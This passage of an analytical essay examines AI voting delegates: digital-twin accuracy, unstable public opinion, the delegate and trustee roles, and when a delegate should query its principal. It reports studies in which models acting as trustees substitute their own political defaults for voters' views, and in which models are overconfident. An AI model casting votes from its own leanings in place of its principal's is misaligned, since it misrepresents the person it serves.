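*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset from Toubia and colleagues, contains more than 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, some repeated to measure consistency. The original digital twins, which are language models simulating these people, were right 71.7% of the time on held-out tasks. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six more models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on 17 of these tasks. The models' accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so newer models brought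 no clear improvement. Most of the tasks test habits of reasoning, such as whether people ignore sunk costs, so accuracy at predicting votes could differ.

Zhang and Ma also tested whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people. For each question, they correlated the twins' answers with the real people's answers to see whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too. Most correlations were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. A twin can be fairly accurate and still fail this test if most people give similar answers and the twin gives a typical one.

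*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used the same dataset to predict outcomes unlike those in the twins' records, and its results are the most discouraging for personal delegates. Twins with a person's complete data had an accuracy of 0.748. Twins with only the person's demographic details had 0.746, a difference well within chance, and random answers had 0.629. Several hundred answers per person therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. They did improve the correlation with people's real answers, though it stayed modest.

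An AI delegate will often need to know about events as well as people. Zhang and Ma tested whether information about events improves predictions, using a survey that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date, or what was happening at the time, hardly changed their accuracy. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%. Events may have mattered little to these answers, but a delegate that can't use the news will struggle with issues that arise from new events.

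### Representatives in a discussion

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, set a different standard. They call a representative good if the group's decision is worth as much to its members with the representative present as with the real person. If $\omega$ is the outcome, $\tau$ the decision process and $Q$ a measure of what the outcome is worth to each participant, they look for the largest gap

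$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q(\omega)\mid \text{people},\tau],\ \mathbb{E}[Q(\omega)\mid \text{representatives},\tau]\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two expected values. A small gap is good.

This approach is appealing because a delegate doesn't have to copy a person's wording or style, but the decision process can hide the delegate's mistakes. If a vote passes by 60 to 40, a delegate could vote against its principal every time without changing the outcome. Taking the maximum over many processes guards against this because the principal's vote would be decisive in some of them, but the experiment used only one.

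In that process, three to five people in the United Kingdom wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, to write the criticisms. Their data came from 2,290 participants. They kept both the people and the questions in the test separate from those in training, a stricter separation than in the Brazilian design.

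Another model estimated how much each participant would value each statement, though no participant confirmed the estimates. By these estimates, participants would value statements revised with fine-tuned representatives about as much as those based on real criticisms. Statements revised with untrained representatives were clearly worse, even when a representative replaced only one person. A larger language model separately compared the revised statements with those based on real criticisms. When a representative replaced only one person, this model rated the statements about equally whichever representative was used, probably because the mediator ignores criticisms that stand out from the rest.

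The representatives could also read the person's own opinion on the question, which a delegate on an unforeseen issue could not. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned, "as I said earlier", that a severe one would drive the rich abroad. The larger fine-tuned model matched this well by raising the same worry, but the participant had evidently already written it down. The experiment tests whether a model can apply a stated opinion to a new text, but not whether it can work out the opinion itself, which is harder.

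### When the model's own views fill the gaps

If a delegate has little information about its principal's view of an issue, it may write what the model would have written for anyone. The Habermolt results described earlier fit this explanation, since the 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike than the 33 that followed an interview on the topic.

Low and colleagues also found similar opinions among agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a variety of models. The 107 opinions from these agents had a mean similarity of 0.747, against 0.745 for those that Habermolt's agents wrote from memory, so the similarity probably isn't specific to one model. Longer profiles went with slightly more similar opinions, with a correlation of 0.15, whereas one would expect the opposite if the profiles helped agents capture individual views. Low and colleagues suggest that the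 models' prior views may be influencing the opinions, though they can't rule out that people with long profiles are more alike.

Finding out whether the delegates were right would require asking the users, because similarity between the delegates' texts doesn't measure accuracy. High similarity may reflect real agreement among users, and delegates that wrote at random would look diverse. The measure also compares whole texts, so stock phrases can raise it even when the positions differ.

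In a vaccine scenario used by Zhang and Ma, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but AI twins on five models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Nearly all the twins gave the same sensible-sounding answer, even though each had a real person's data.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's prediction for a voter on a political question matched the model's own default, meaning its vote when the prompt described no voter. On contested issues such as immigration, the two matched for 57% of voters with Claude Sonnet and up to 65% with Claude Haiku. The defaults tended to be liberal. The voters were 100 fictional biographies written by GPT-4o, so there were no true votes to check the predictions against, and many of these voters might well have agreed with the default.

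A better check would compare a delegate's error rates for people who agree and disagree with the model's default answers. A delegate that fills gaps with those defaults would make more mistakes for people who disagree. The Brazilian models' lower accuracy for conservatives is consistent with this bias, though conservatives' choices may have been harder to predict for other reasons.

### What researchers have tested for each kind of new issue

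AI delegates' predictions have the most evidence behind them when the issue is a new instance of a familiar question. In Fish, Gölz and colleagues' *Generative Social Choice*, people wrote about their views on abortion policy, and a language model predicted how far they would agree with statements they hadn't seen. The researchers found these predictions accurate. The Swiss questionnaire experiments, which predicted missing answers from related ones, also provide evidence of this kind. The evidence doesn't include a comparison with the simplest alternative, a rule that repeats the voter's last answer.

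The pairwise choices are the closest thing to a test of issues that combine familiar considerations in a new way, because people have to rank one good cause above another. But choosing between clean energy and cheaper medicines differs from voting on a single measure that advances one of your principles and violates another. Some of the Stanford proposals were probably of that type, but the published results don't separate them. A researcher could do so fairly easily by scoring only the measures where one reason in a person's profile favors a yes vote and another favors a no vote.

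A delegate that learns its principal's views from general questions may have trouble predicting votes on unseen issues, because those views may not carry over to specific measures. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), nine language models read the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums and voted on them. A model's answers to the Smartvote questionnaire didn't predict which way it leaned in the referendums. However, nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and people may be more consistent than models.

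Almost no research has tested whether a delegate can predict one person's vote when an issue raises considerations that person has never weighed. The drop in performance on phones in schools and flexible working is a bad sign, although many people already have opinions on both. The dates in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis would allow a proper test, since it builds agents from Swiss lawmakers' records up to 2023 and has them write position statements on twelve measures that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. But each agent was told how its lawmaker had voted, on the grounds that no lawmaker would realistically let an agent vote alone on national decisions.

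Swiss referendums would suit a test on ordinary voters as well. They take place four times a year, and the parties' published recommendations provide a party-line baseline for every measure. Researchers could interview voters now, freeze their delegates, and later compare the delegates' votes with the voters' own on measures nobody has yet proposed.

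## When the principal has no settled opinion

Testing a delegate by comparing its vote with the principal's assumes that the principal has an opinion to match. She may not have one on an issue she has never considered. She will probably still answer if asked, but her answer may depend more on the circumstances at that moment than on anything lasting about her.

### Answers that people make up on the spot

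The political scientist Philip Converse raised this doubt in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). His data came from interviewers who asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the ten expected from coin tosses.

Suppose a share $s$ of people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. People with fixed opinions always repeat their answers, and the others do so half the time, so

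$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.65,$$

which gives $s = 0.3$. On this reading, seven people in ten had no opinion on the question they were answering. A delegate that knew every real opinion perfectly would still match only 65% of the answers, because nobody can predict a coin toss.

People who gradually changed their minds could also produce 13 in 20, but then agreement would keep falling over a longer gap. It didn't on the question of whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. Converse called the random answers non-attitudes. His two-group account fitted other questions less well.

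John Zaller takes a more favourable view of voters in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argues that people hold many considerations, often conflicting, and answer a question using whichever come to mind, which a recent news story or the previous question can affect. Suppose 60% of a voter's considerations favour rent control, three come to mind at random, and she goes with the majority of the three. She says yes with probability $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4$, or about 65%, and gives the same answer on two separate days only 54% of the time. She would look to an interviewer much like one of Converse's coin-tossers. But she leans towards rent control, and a delegate that knew the balance of her considerations would have a good reason to vote for it.

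In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a poor chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that careless experiments had produced the effect, but they found it again.

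The usual explanation is that people build a preference while they answer, and the question affects what they build. They pay more attention to the size of the prize when asked to price a bet, and to the odds when asked to choose between bets.

A delegate that trades votes could run into the same problem, because it has to know how much its principal cares about each issue. It could ask whether she would rather have the library or the park, or how much extra tax she would pay for each. If the two methods rank them in opposite orders, both answers are sincere, and there may be no further fact about which one she wants more. Votes differ from gambles, but *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that in politics too, the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, and that polls seldom capture those preferences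 objectively.

### Whether stable values can settle a new question

One could reply that a principal with no opinion about delivery robots can still have firm opinions about who should pay for streets. Her values would then settle the new question, even if her answer to any particular survey question is shaky.

There is decent evidence that people's underlying views are steadier than their answers to single survey questions. Christopher Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that much of the instability Converse found came from vague questions, and that people's views were far steadier once he corrected for this. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same subject and found that the averages were much more stable over time than the single answers.

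Averaging works because random errors cancel out. If any two answers on a subject have a correlation of $\rho$, then two separate averages of $k$ answers each have a correlation of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.4$, averages of ten answers correlate at 0.87. This is a good argument for long interviews, and for a delegate that relies more on the pattern of a principal's answers than on any single answer.

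But the delegate votes on one measure at a time, so the randomness in a single answer is no longer averaged out. Under the same assumptions, the average of ten answers correlates at only 0.59 with one further answer on the same subject. Part of the gap is noise in how the principal would answer that day, which the delegate needn't copy. The rest comes from the particulars of the measure, and the delegate does need to get those right.

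The principal's values also have to agree with one another. Hall's views on transparency and ideology were stable, but they conflicted on the Microsoft proposal. Someone who had never compared those two values would have to work out their relative weight while reading the proposal, and Lichtenstein and Slovic would expect her to construct that kind of judgment. So the reply covers unforeseen issues on which her values agree, but it is much weaker where they conflict.

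A language model may also make the principal's views seem more consistent than they are. In one study, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* asked people and their digital twins about consumer fees and price regulation. Conservatives were less keen on regulation, and this link was stronger among the twins than among the people. The researchers suspect that the models relied on the textbook association between conservatives and free markets, while people drew more on their own circumstances. A delegate with this fault would cast a firm, ideologically consistent vote for someone who had mixed feelings or none, and no one could tell that from the vote.

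### Four votes from one principal

Even a delegate with a complete profile of its principal needs a defined target to predict. The target could be what the principal would answer now, after reading the proposal, or after deliberating with other people, or it could be what would serve her interests.

All four can differ on the 50-cent charge on robot deliveries, which would pay for footpath repairs. The principal wants people who use the street to pay for it but dislikes taxes that fall hardest on the poor. Suppose she also has groceries delivered by robot twice a week.

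| What the delegate aims for | What would decide her vote | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer now | She sees only the title and thinks of the parking charge she supported. | yes |
| Her answer after reading | The text lets companies add the charge to customers' bills, including grocery bills. | no |
| Her answer after deliberation | A neighbour who uses a wheelchair describes the broken footpaths, and a council officer explains that repairs will start in the poorest districts. | yes |
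| Her interests | She would pay $52 a year, and the repairs won't reach her street for a decade. | no |

The principal is the same person with the same values in every row, but her answer after reading differs from her answer after deliberation. Even a perfect prediction of the first would be wrong about the second. Somebody has to choose which one the delegate should use, because no amount of extra data about her can settle that.

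Deliberation has no single result, because the result depends on who takes part. If she had sat next to a housebound pensioner who depends on deliveries, she might have stayed with no. A delegate that aims for her considered view therefore has to simulate a particular conversation, and whoever designs the delegate chooses the participants. Her interests are just as hard to determine. The $52 is easy to count, but if she is 75 and has a bad hip, smoother footpaths near the shops may be worth far more to her.

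The four also differ in how easily a researcher could check them. To check a prediction of her answer now, the researcher only has to ask her. Checking a prediction of her answer after reading means giving her the text first, as the Stanford instructors did with their students, and checking one of her answer after deliberation means holding the deliberation. Nobody has a test of her interests that everyone would accept. Most of the accuracy figures for AI delegates concern quick answers to survey questions, which are the easiest to collect and probably the least worth representing.

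A model meant to predict what its principal thinks can also drift, without anyone intending it, into guessing what she would think if she had read up on the subject. In the study of consumer fees, the digital twins were much more accurate about the definitions of the fees than the people they were imitating. A twin with that extra knowledge can't give the answer its principal would give now. Its vote is closer to a guess about her informed opinion, but its maker may report it as a prediction of her current one.

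### Burke, Pitkin and the two roles

Political theorists have argued for centuries about a version of this choice, which is whether a representative should act as a delegate, voting as the people represented would vote now, or as a trustee, voting as the representative judges best for them. An AI delegate can take either role, despite its name. Voting as the principal would after reading or deliberation falls between the two, since it starts from her values but adds information she doesn't have.

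Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of the trustee role in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament. He told them that a representative owes his voters his judgment, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Part of his argument was that members of Parliament hear a debate before they vote, while constituents hundreds of miles away would be giving instructions without having heard it. An AI delegate that has read the whole voter guide has a similar advantage over a principal who has read none of it.

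Burke's argument only partly applies to AI delegates, though. He told Bristol that Parliament should pursue the good of the whole nation, and that he would not act as an agent for one city's interests. An AI trustee that looks after one person's interests is much closer to the agent he refused to be. Burke also had to face his voters again, and by 1780 his positions had made him so unpopular in Bristol that he withdrew from the election there. A principal can dismiss her AI delegate at any time, but she won't know to do so unless she notices what it is doing.

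Hanna Pitkin tried to settle the dispute in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She thought both sides were partly right, because a representative who regularly does the opposite of what people want isn't representing them, and one who only carries out instructions isn't exercising any judgment. On her view, a representative should act in people's interests, use his own judgment, and remain responsive to their wishes. His judgment and their wishes should seldom conflict, and when they do, he owes them an explanation.

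When the principal has no view on an issue, the delegate has no wish of hers to override, so using judgment on her behalf isn't obviously presumptuous. But she must be able to see the vote and the reasons for it, and to object. Pitkin adds that the people represented must themselves be capable of judgment and action. Otherwise the relationship is closer to a guardian's care for a child.

### What happened when models acted as trustees

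Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles in *From Delegates to Trustees*, their study of 100 fictional American voters. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku voted on their behalf on 15 policies. Ten were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five, which included vaccination and carbon emissions. Each policy also appeared in an opposite wording.

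In the delegate role, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. In the trustee role, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for the person, in the short term and in the long term. The scores then went into a formula:

$$U_{\text{yes}} = \alpha\, u_{\text{short, yes}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long, yes}}$$

$$U_{\text{no}} = \alpha\, u_{\text{short, no}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long, no}}$$

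The trustee votes yes if $U_{\text{yes}}$ is larger and no otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where only the long term counts, to 1, where only the short term does. In another version, the model scored six five-year periods, and the formula became

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \delta^t u_t,$$

where a discount factor $\delta$ close to 1 gives distant years almost as much weight as the next five.

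Maria, one of the fictional voters, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. When the proposal was universal healthcare, Claude predicted in the delegate role that she would vote no because of her views on markets and limited government. In the trustee role, it scored yes at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and no at 75 and 50. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the short-term score, then $U_{\text{yes}} = 70 - 15\alpha$ and $U_{\text{no}} = 50 + 25\alpha$, so the trustee votes yes whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.5. Whoever configures the software chooses $\alpha$, and the trustee's vote for Maria depends on that choice.

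GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, another Republican, would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it gave her scores of 85 and 90 with the pension and 50 and 40 without it, so it votes yes at every value of $\alpha$. She is in poor health and supports her family, so the money would help.

The scores leave out what Margaret thinks is right. The prompts asked about benefits to the person, which one prompt listed as financial, social, personal and professional. But people often vote based on what they think the government owes everyone, regardless of how it affects them. Under the same scoring, a trustee would cast a rich voter's vote against higher taxes even if she believed in them. Such a trustee may treat its principal as more selfish than she is, more because of the prompts than because of the trustee role itself.

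On the contested policies, trustee votes that gave most weight to the long term moved towards each model's own default vote:

| Model | Votes matching the default, delegate role | Votes matching the default, trustee role |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Across the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% in the delegate role to 92% in the trustee role. Support for the opposite proposal, to limit or reduce immigration, fell from roughly 30% to 12%, so the rise wasn't just a habit of saying yes.

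The shift was uneven across parties. Republican voters' votes matched the default 19% of the time in the delegate role and 62% in the trustee role. Independents went from 78% to 81%, and Democrats fell from 92% to 86%, so the gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 points to 24. Weighted by the makeup of the 100 biographies (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents), the overall rise was about 14 points, and Republicans account for all of it. The simpler explanation is that the scores reflected the models' own political leanings, though it is possible that Republicans and Democrats have much the same long-term interests and only Republicans are mistaken about theirs.

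On the policies where experts agreed, the trustee role looked better. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because trustees bring votes closer to expert opinion when experts agree but closer to the model's own leanings when they don't.

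The experiment can't quite establish the first half of that. Fulay and colleagues report that the models' defaults agreed with the experts on these five issues, so votes that simply moved towards the default would also have moved towards expert opinion, whether or not the model had reasoned about anyone's welfare. A better test would use issues on which a model's default is wrong by expert standards, and check whether its trustee votes follow the default or the experts.

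The opposite wordings also showed that some models supported both a policy and its opposite. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted 97% of the time to raise tariffs on most imports and 100% of the time to keep them low. It voted at the same rates to ban genetically modified food and to allow it. Claude Haiku did nearly the same on modified food. A model that scores both a policy and its opposite as good for almost everyone isn't estimating people's interests. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini was too weak for the task. On the expert-backed policies, it was the only model that moved away from expert opinion on average.

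The models didn't represent real voters, so nobody could check whether the trustee votes would have served them. The models are also several generations old. Newer ones would probably contradict themselves less, but it is harder to guess whether they would drift less towards their defaults, since the two larger models in the study showed bigger gaps between the roles than their smaller counterparts did.

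Fulay and colleagues want any move towards the trustee role to be explicit to the user, which seems like the minimum. They also warn that if many people's assistants became trustees, the companies that supply the models would gain a great deal of power over decisions. A principal with no opinion is most exposed to this, because she has no view of her own to help her notice if her assistant's votes drift.

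### The objection that delegation erodes opinions

Suppose a delegate avoids all these faults and does exactly what its principal would want. There is still an objection to using it, which goes roughly like this:

1. On many issues, people have no settled opinion until they have to decide.
2. They form one largely through the work of deciding: reading, arguing, and committing to a vote.
3. People whose AI delegates vote for them do less of this work.
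4. So they end up with fewer opinions and reasons of their own.
5. A delegate needs those opinions and reasons in order to vote on anything new.

If all of this is true, widespread delegation wears away the preferences it depends on, and the model's defaults fill the space.

Lazar and Manuali (2024) object in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* that predicting people's votes treats preferences as static, when people change their views by engaging with one another. They also argue that people don't develop civic virtue by delegating their decisions. They would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, but see good uses for them in the surrounding public debate. Gudiño-Rosero, who builds digital twins of voters in his own research, warns that citizens who become confident that their twins will vote as they wish may care less about understanding what they are voting for. He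 calls this danger "political deskilling", and ends his thesis by advising against handing political decisions to autonomous AI.

Survey evidence supports the claim that people lack settled opinions, at least on obscure issues. Most of Converse's respondents seem to have had no real opinion on many of the questions, even though they lived in a democracy with regular elections and had no AI delegates. If ordinary voting leaves people with so few opinions on policy, delegation has fewer opinions to erode.

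It is also unclear how much people learn from voting itself. Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks tested this in *Does Compulsory Voting Lead to More Informed and Engaged Citizens?* (2008), an experiment in which some young people in Quebec would be paid only if they voted in a provincial election, while others would be paid either way. The incentive to vote produced little or no extra political knowledge. The objection is more convincing if people learn from discussion and argument, as Lazar and Manuali suppose, because someone can vote without either.

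People with delegates would probably put less work into forming their own opinions, though nobody has followed a group of users for long enough to measure this. The best hint comes from Habermolt, where few users ever revised what their agents had written. Little was at stake in those debates, so people might check more carefully if the votes counted. Low and Duys, who built the site, say that when users don't come back, an agent stops representing them and starts to reflect the company behind its model.

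A profile also goes out of date. If a tenth of a principal's opinions change each year and she never updates the record, only 59% will be unchanged after five years. A delegate could ask her about new issues as they come up. This would keep the profile from going out of date as quickly and make her think about the issues, but it would take up her time. The questions would also influence her opinions, as with the parent asked about a social media ban.

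Revel and Pénigaud raise a different objection, which would hold even if delegation eroded nothing. When people vote, they determine for themselves how their preferences count. A model that reads their words and assigns them a position does this for them in a way they can hardly inspect, and nobody can hold the model morally responsible for the result. The objection grows stronger the more seriously one takes the idea that people construct their preferences as they decide. If a principal has no preference until she decides, a delegate that votes before then has no preference to report and is making the decision for her.

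### The reply that most people skip these votes

Defenders of delegation answer that the objection compares AI delegates with citizens who form a view on every issue, and that few such citizens exist. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that would vote on every piece of legislation, and notes that it is hard to imagine each citizen forming an opinion on each act, or even finding the time to vote on it. Low and Duys accept that people sharpen their views and build civic habits by arguing, and that sending an agent instead could let those skills decay. But they want agents for decisions in which people now take no part, where an agent would not replace any practice its principal would otherwise have had.

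This is a good reply where participation is low. Suppose that about 30 of 100 individual investors now vote and, on a generous assumption, think about it first. If all 100 get delegates, the 70 who never voted lose nothing. But if half of the 30 voters stop paying attention, 15 fewer people will form opinions, and the total will recover only if at least 15 of the 70 (about one in five) start to take an interest because their delegates tell them what is going on. Nobody knows whether one in five is realistic. Vanguard's 2% take-up suggests that it isn't, although choosing from a menu of policies is less interesting than answering a question about one's own views.

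*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help citizens put their views into words and understand one another's, rather than speak for them. Using such an assistant would give citizens practice in the skills that Gudiño-Rosero worries about. But it would require them to participate, and delegates are supposed to solve the problem of citizens not participating.

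The reply is weaker for contests near the top of a public ballot, which voters already research. A delegate would replace real thought there, but very little further down, where voters guess or leave a blank. A principal could therefore vote on the measures she would have studied herself and leave the rest to the delegate.

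## When the delegate should ask its principal

A principal who leaves part of her ballot to an AI delegate will still have views on some of those measures. If the delegate can't tell what they are, it can send her a query, which is a question it asks before voting. Vitalik Buterin wants his AI stewards to consult their users when they are unsure how the user would vote and the issue is important. Schneier and Sanders propose much the same in AI Frontiers. Their proxy votes without consulting its owner if her past behaviour makes her position clear, and otherwise asks her. She could submit her own vote on the issues she cares about most.

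Software can't apply this rule until someone says how unsure is unsure enough, and how important an issue has to be.

### What a question is worth

Let $p$ be the chance that the delegate's predicted vote matches the principal's considered view. Let $q$ be the chance that her answer to a query matches that view, which is below 1 if she might misread the question or answer on a whim. Let $L$ be the loss from a vote that doesn't match her considered view, and let $c$ be the value of the time and attention the query takes from her, in the same units.

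If the delegate votes without asking, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If it asks and follows her answer, the expected loss is $(1-q)L + c$. Asking is better when

$$(q-p)L > c.$$

Suppose a wrong vote costs 10 and a query costs 2:

| Chance the prediction is right ($p$) | Chance her answer is right ($q$) | Benefit of asking, $(q-p)L$ | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | no |
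| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.5 | no |

The delegate is less sure in the last row than in the second, but asking is worth even less, because the principal's answer is barely more reliable than the delegate's guess.

On a yes-or-no issue, $p$ is never below 0.5, since a delegate that expected to be wrong more often than right would cast the opposite vote. With these costs, a query is therefore worthwhile only if $q$ is above 0.7. The voter in the earlier example, whose considerations favoured rent control by 60 to 40, would answer in line with that balance about 65% of the time, so a delegate shouldn't ask her even if its own prediction is a coin toss. Asking helps least on issues where the principal has no view, although the delegate needs the most help with them.

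The delegate can raise $q$ by sending its principal the arguments along with the question, but she then has more to read. Suppose $p$ is 0.55. A bare question with $q = 0.65$ brings a benefit of 1, which is less than the burden of 2 it places on her. A short briefing that raises $q$ to 0.9 brings a benefit of 3.5, so it is worth sending if the burden of reading it is less than 3.5.

$L$ is the hardest of these numbers to set. If a voter cares only about the result, her loss from a wrong vote is her stake in the issue multiplied by the chance that one vote decides it. In a statewide election, that chance is so small that hardly any query would be worth ten seconds of her time. The rule only makes sense for public ballots if $L$ also measures how much she minds being misrepresented, and only she can say how much that is. Schneier and Sanders would let each owner choose how often her proxy consults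 her, which amounts to letting her set $c$.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of the rule for AI agents that book flights or shop. The agent lists possible questions, predicts the user's likely answers to each, and calculates how much knowing the answer would improve its choice on average. It asks the question whose expected improvement most exceeds the burden of asking, and it acts if no question's improvement exceeds that burden.

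Rearranging the inequality shows that the delegate should ask when $p < q - c/L$, so the right confidence threshold rises with the stakes, $L$. With $q = 1$ and $c = 2$, it is 80% for an issue with $L = 10$ but 96% for one with $L = 50$. The usual alternative, a fixed threshold such as 80%, ignores this difference. Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing guessing games about animals, where a right answer scored 1 point, with medical diagnoses, where it scored 10. When the penalty per question was low, their agent scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. Across all their tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned method in 18 of 20 conditions.

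In the task closest to voting, the agent saw a user's flight choices from five rounds and had to predict her next one. But every simulated user had definite preferences, so these experiments don't include anyone who would make up an answer on the spot.

### A few questions for many votes

Most principals will put up with only a few queries, however many would pass the test one at a time. If each takes about the same effort, the delegate should rank the issues by $(q-p)L$ and ask from the top. Suppose a principal allows two questions on this ballot:

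| Issue | $p$ | $q$ | $L$ | Benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 0.60 | 0.95 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Death penalty | 0.95 | 1.00 | 50 | 2.5 |
| School bond | 0.85 | 0.95 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Robot delivery charge | 0.65 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Keeping a judge in office | 0.50 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.2 |

The delegate should ask about rent control and the death penalty, for a total benefit of 6.0. If it asked about the two issues on which it was least confident, it would ask about the judge instead of the death penalty, and the total would be only 3.7. The principal has probably never heard of the judge, so her answer would be close to a guess. The delegate is almost certainly right about her view on the death penalty, but a mistake would matter so much to her that it is worth checking.

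*When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a similar problem for AI tools in general. It represents a user's preferences as a string of yes-or-no values. The tool asks about some of them and guesses the rest, and the user's satisfaction depends on how many questions it asks and how close the result is to what she wanted.

One answer can also help with votes on later ballots. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which asking about a preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing it improves each task that uses it by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current task will never ask, because it would lose 0.10 overall. Over four such tasks, however, the answer adds 0.20, which is more than the penalty, so the agent should have asked.

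The same thing can happen with votes. Suppose that knowing whether a principal thinks users of a public service should pay for it would make the delegate seven percentage points more accurate on one measure a year for four years. With $L = 10$, each improvement is worth 0.7, less than the 2 needed to justify a query, but together they are worth 2.8. Even if the answer loses a tenth of its value each year as her opinions change, the total is 2.4.

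Wang and colleagues measured how often this matters, using simulated users with 27 attributes each and an agent that ran errands such as booking travel and arranging meetings. Over 20 tasks, 34% of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers could be reused in later tasks. An agent that considered only the current task asked about 5% of these, and one that also considered future tasks asked about 80%. The second agent probably asked about too many, since a planner with perfect knowledge of the future asked about only 45% and gained more from them.

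They also compared agents over ten tasks, subtracting the cost of the questions and of the personal information that users disclosed:

| Way of choosing questions | Questions asked | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Let the language model pick the most important questions | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| Value each question by the current task | not compared here | 6.66 |
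| Count future tasks as well | about 3.7 | 6.76 |

Asking everything produced the best bookings, but the improvement didn't justify the extra questions. The difference between the last two rows is small and could be due to chance. The third row should worry designers of voting delegates. When the language model judged for itself which facts were worth asking about, it did worse than asking nothing, and it still did slightly worse when the researchers limited it to as much questioning as the best method used. The model was Qwen3-8B, which is small, so a stronger one might choose better. But a designer probably shouldn't just tell a delegate to "ask about anything important".

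### Delegates that are confidently wrong

A delegate can only estimate $p$, and the rule fails if the estimate is too high. Suppose it is 90% confident in a prediction that has only a 60% chance of being right. With $L = 10$, $c = 2$ and a principal who knows her own mind, it calculates that the benefit of asking is 1 and votes without asking, although the true benefit is 4.

The mistake is also hard to discover because the delegate asks only when its confidence is low, so it never learns whether its confident predictions are right. One remedy is to ask a few questions at random, including some where the delegate is confident. In a similar proposal by Schneier and Sanders, a proxy would guess its owner's response to a real or invented policy question and then check with her, so that both would learn how far to trust its guesses.

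Such checks take many questions. If a delegate claims 90% accuracy and its principal answers 20 test questions, she could distrust it if it gets 14 or fewer right. This rule would reject a delegate whose true accuracy is 60% about 87% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 90% about 1% of the time. But 20 questions may be more than she would otherwise answer about the whole ballot.

A delegate is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the votes it predicts with 80% confidence are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A delegate with this pattern would consult its principal unnecessarily on easy issues such as library bonds and fail to consult her on questions she has never considered.

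Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, tested calibration on a task quite close to predicting votes. They gave a model between 3 and 71 of a person's past reactions to reader comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, and had it predict whether that person would like or dislike another comment. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer.

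| Predictor | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the person's past reactions that were likes | 59% | 66% | 63% | 6 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 54% | 75% | 72% | 20 points |
| Ministral 3 8B after fine-tuning | 76% | 78% | 66% | 0.6 points |

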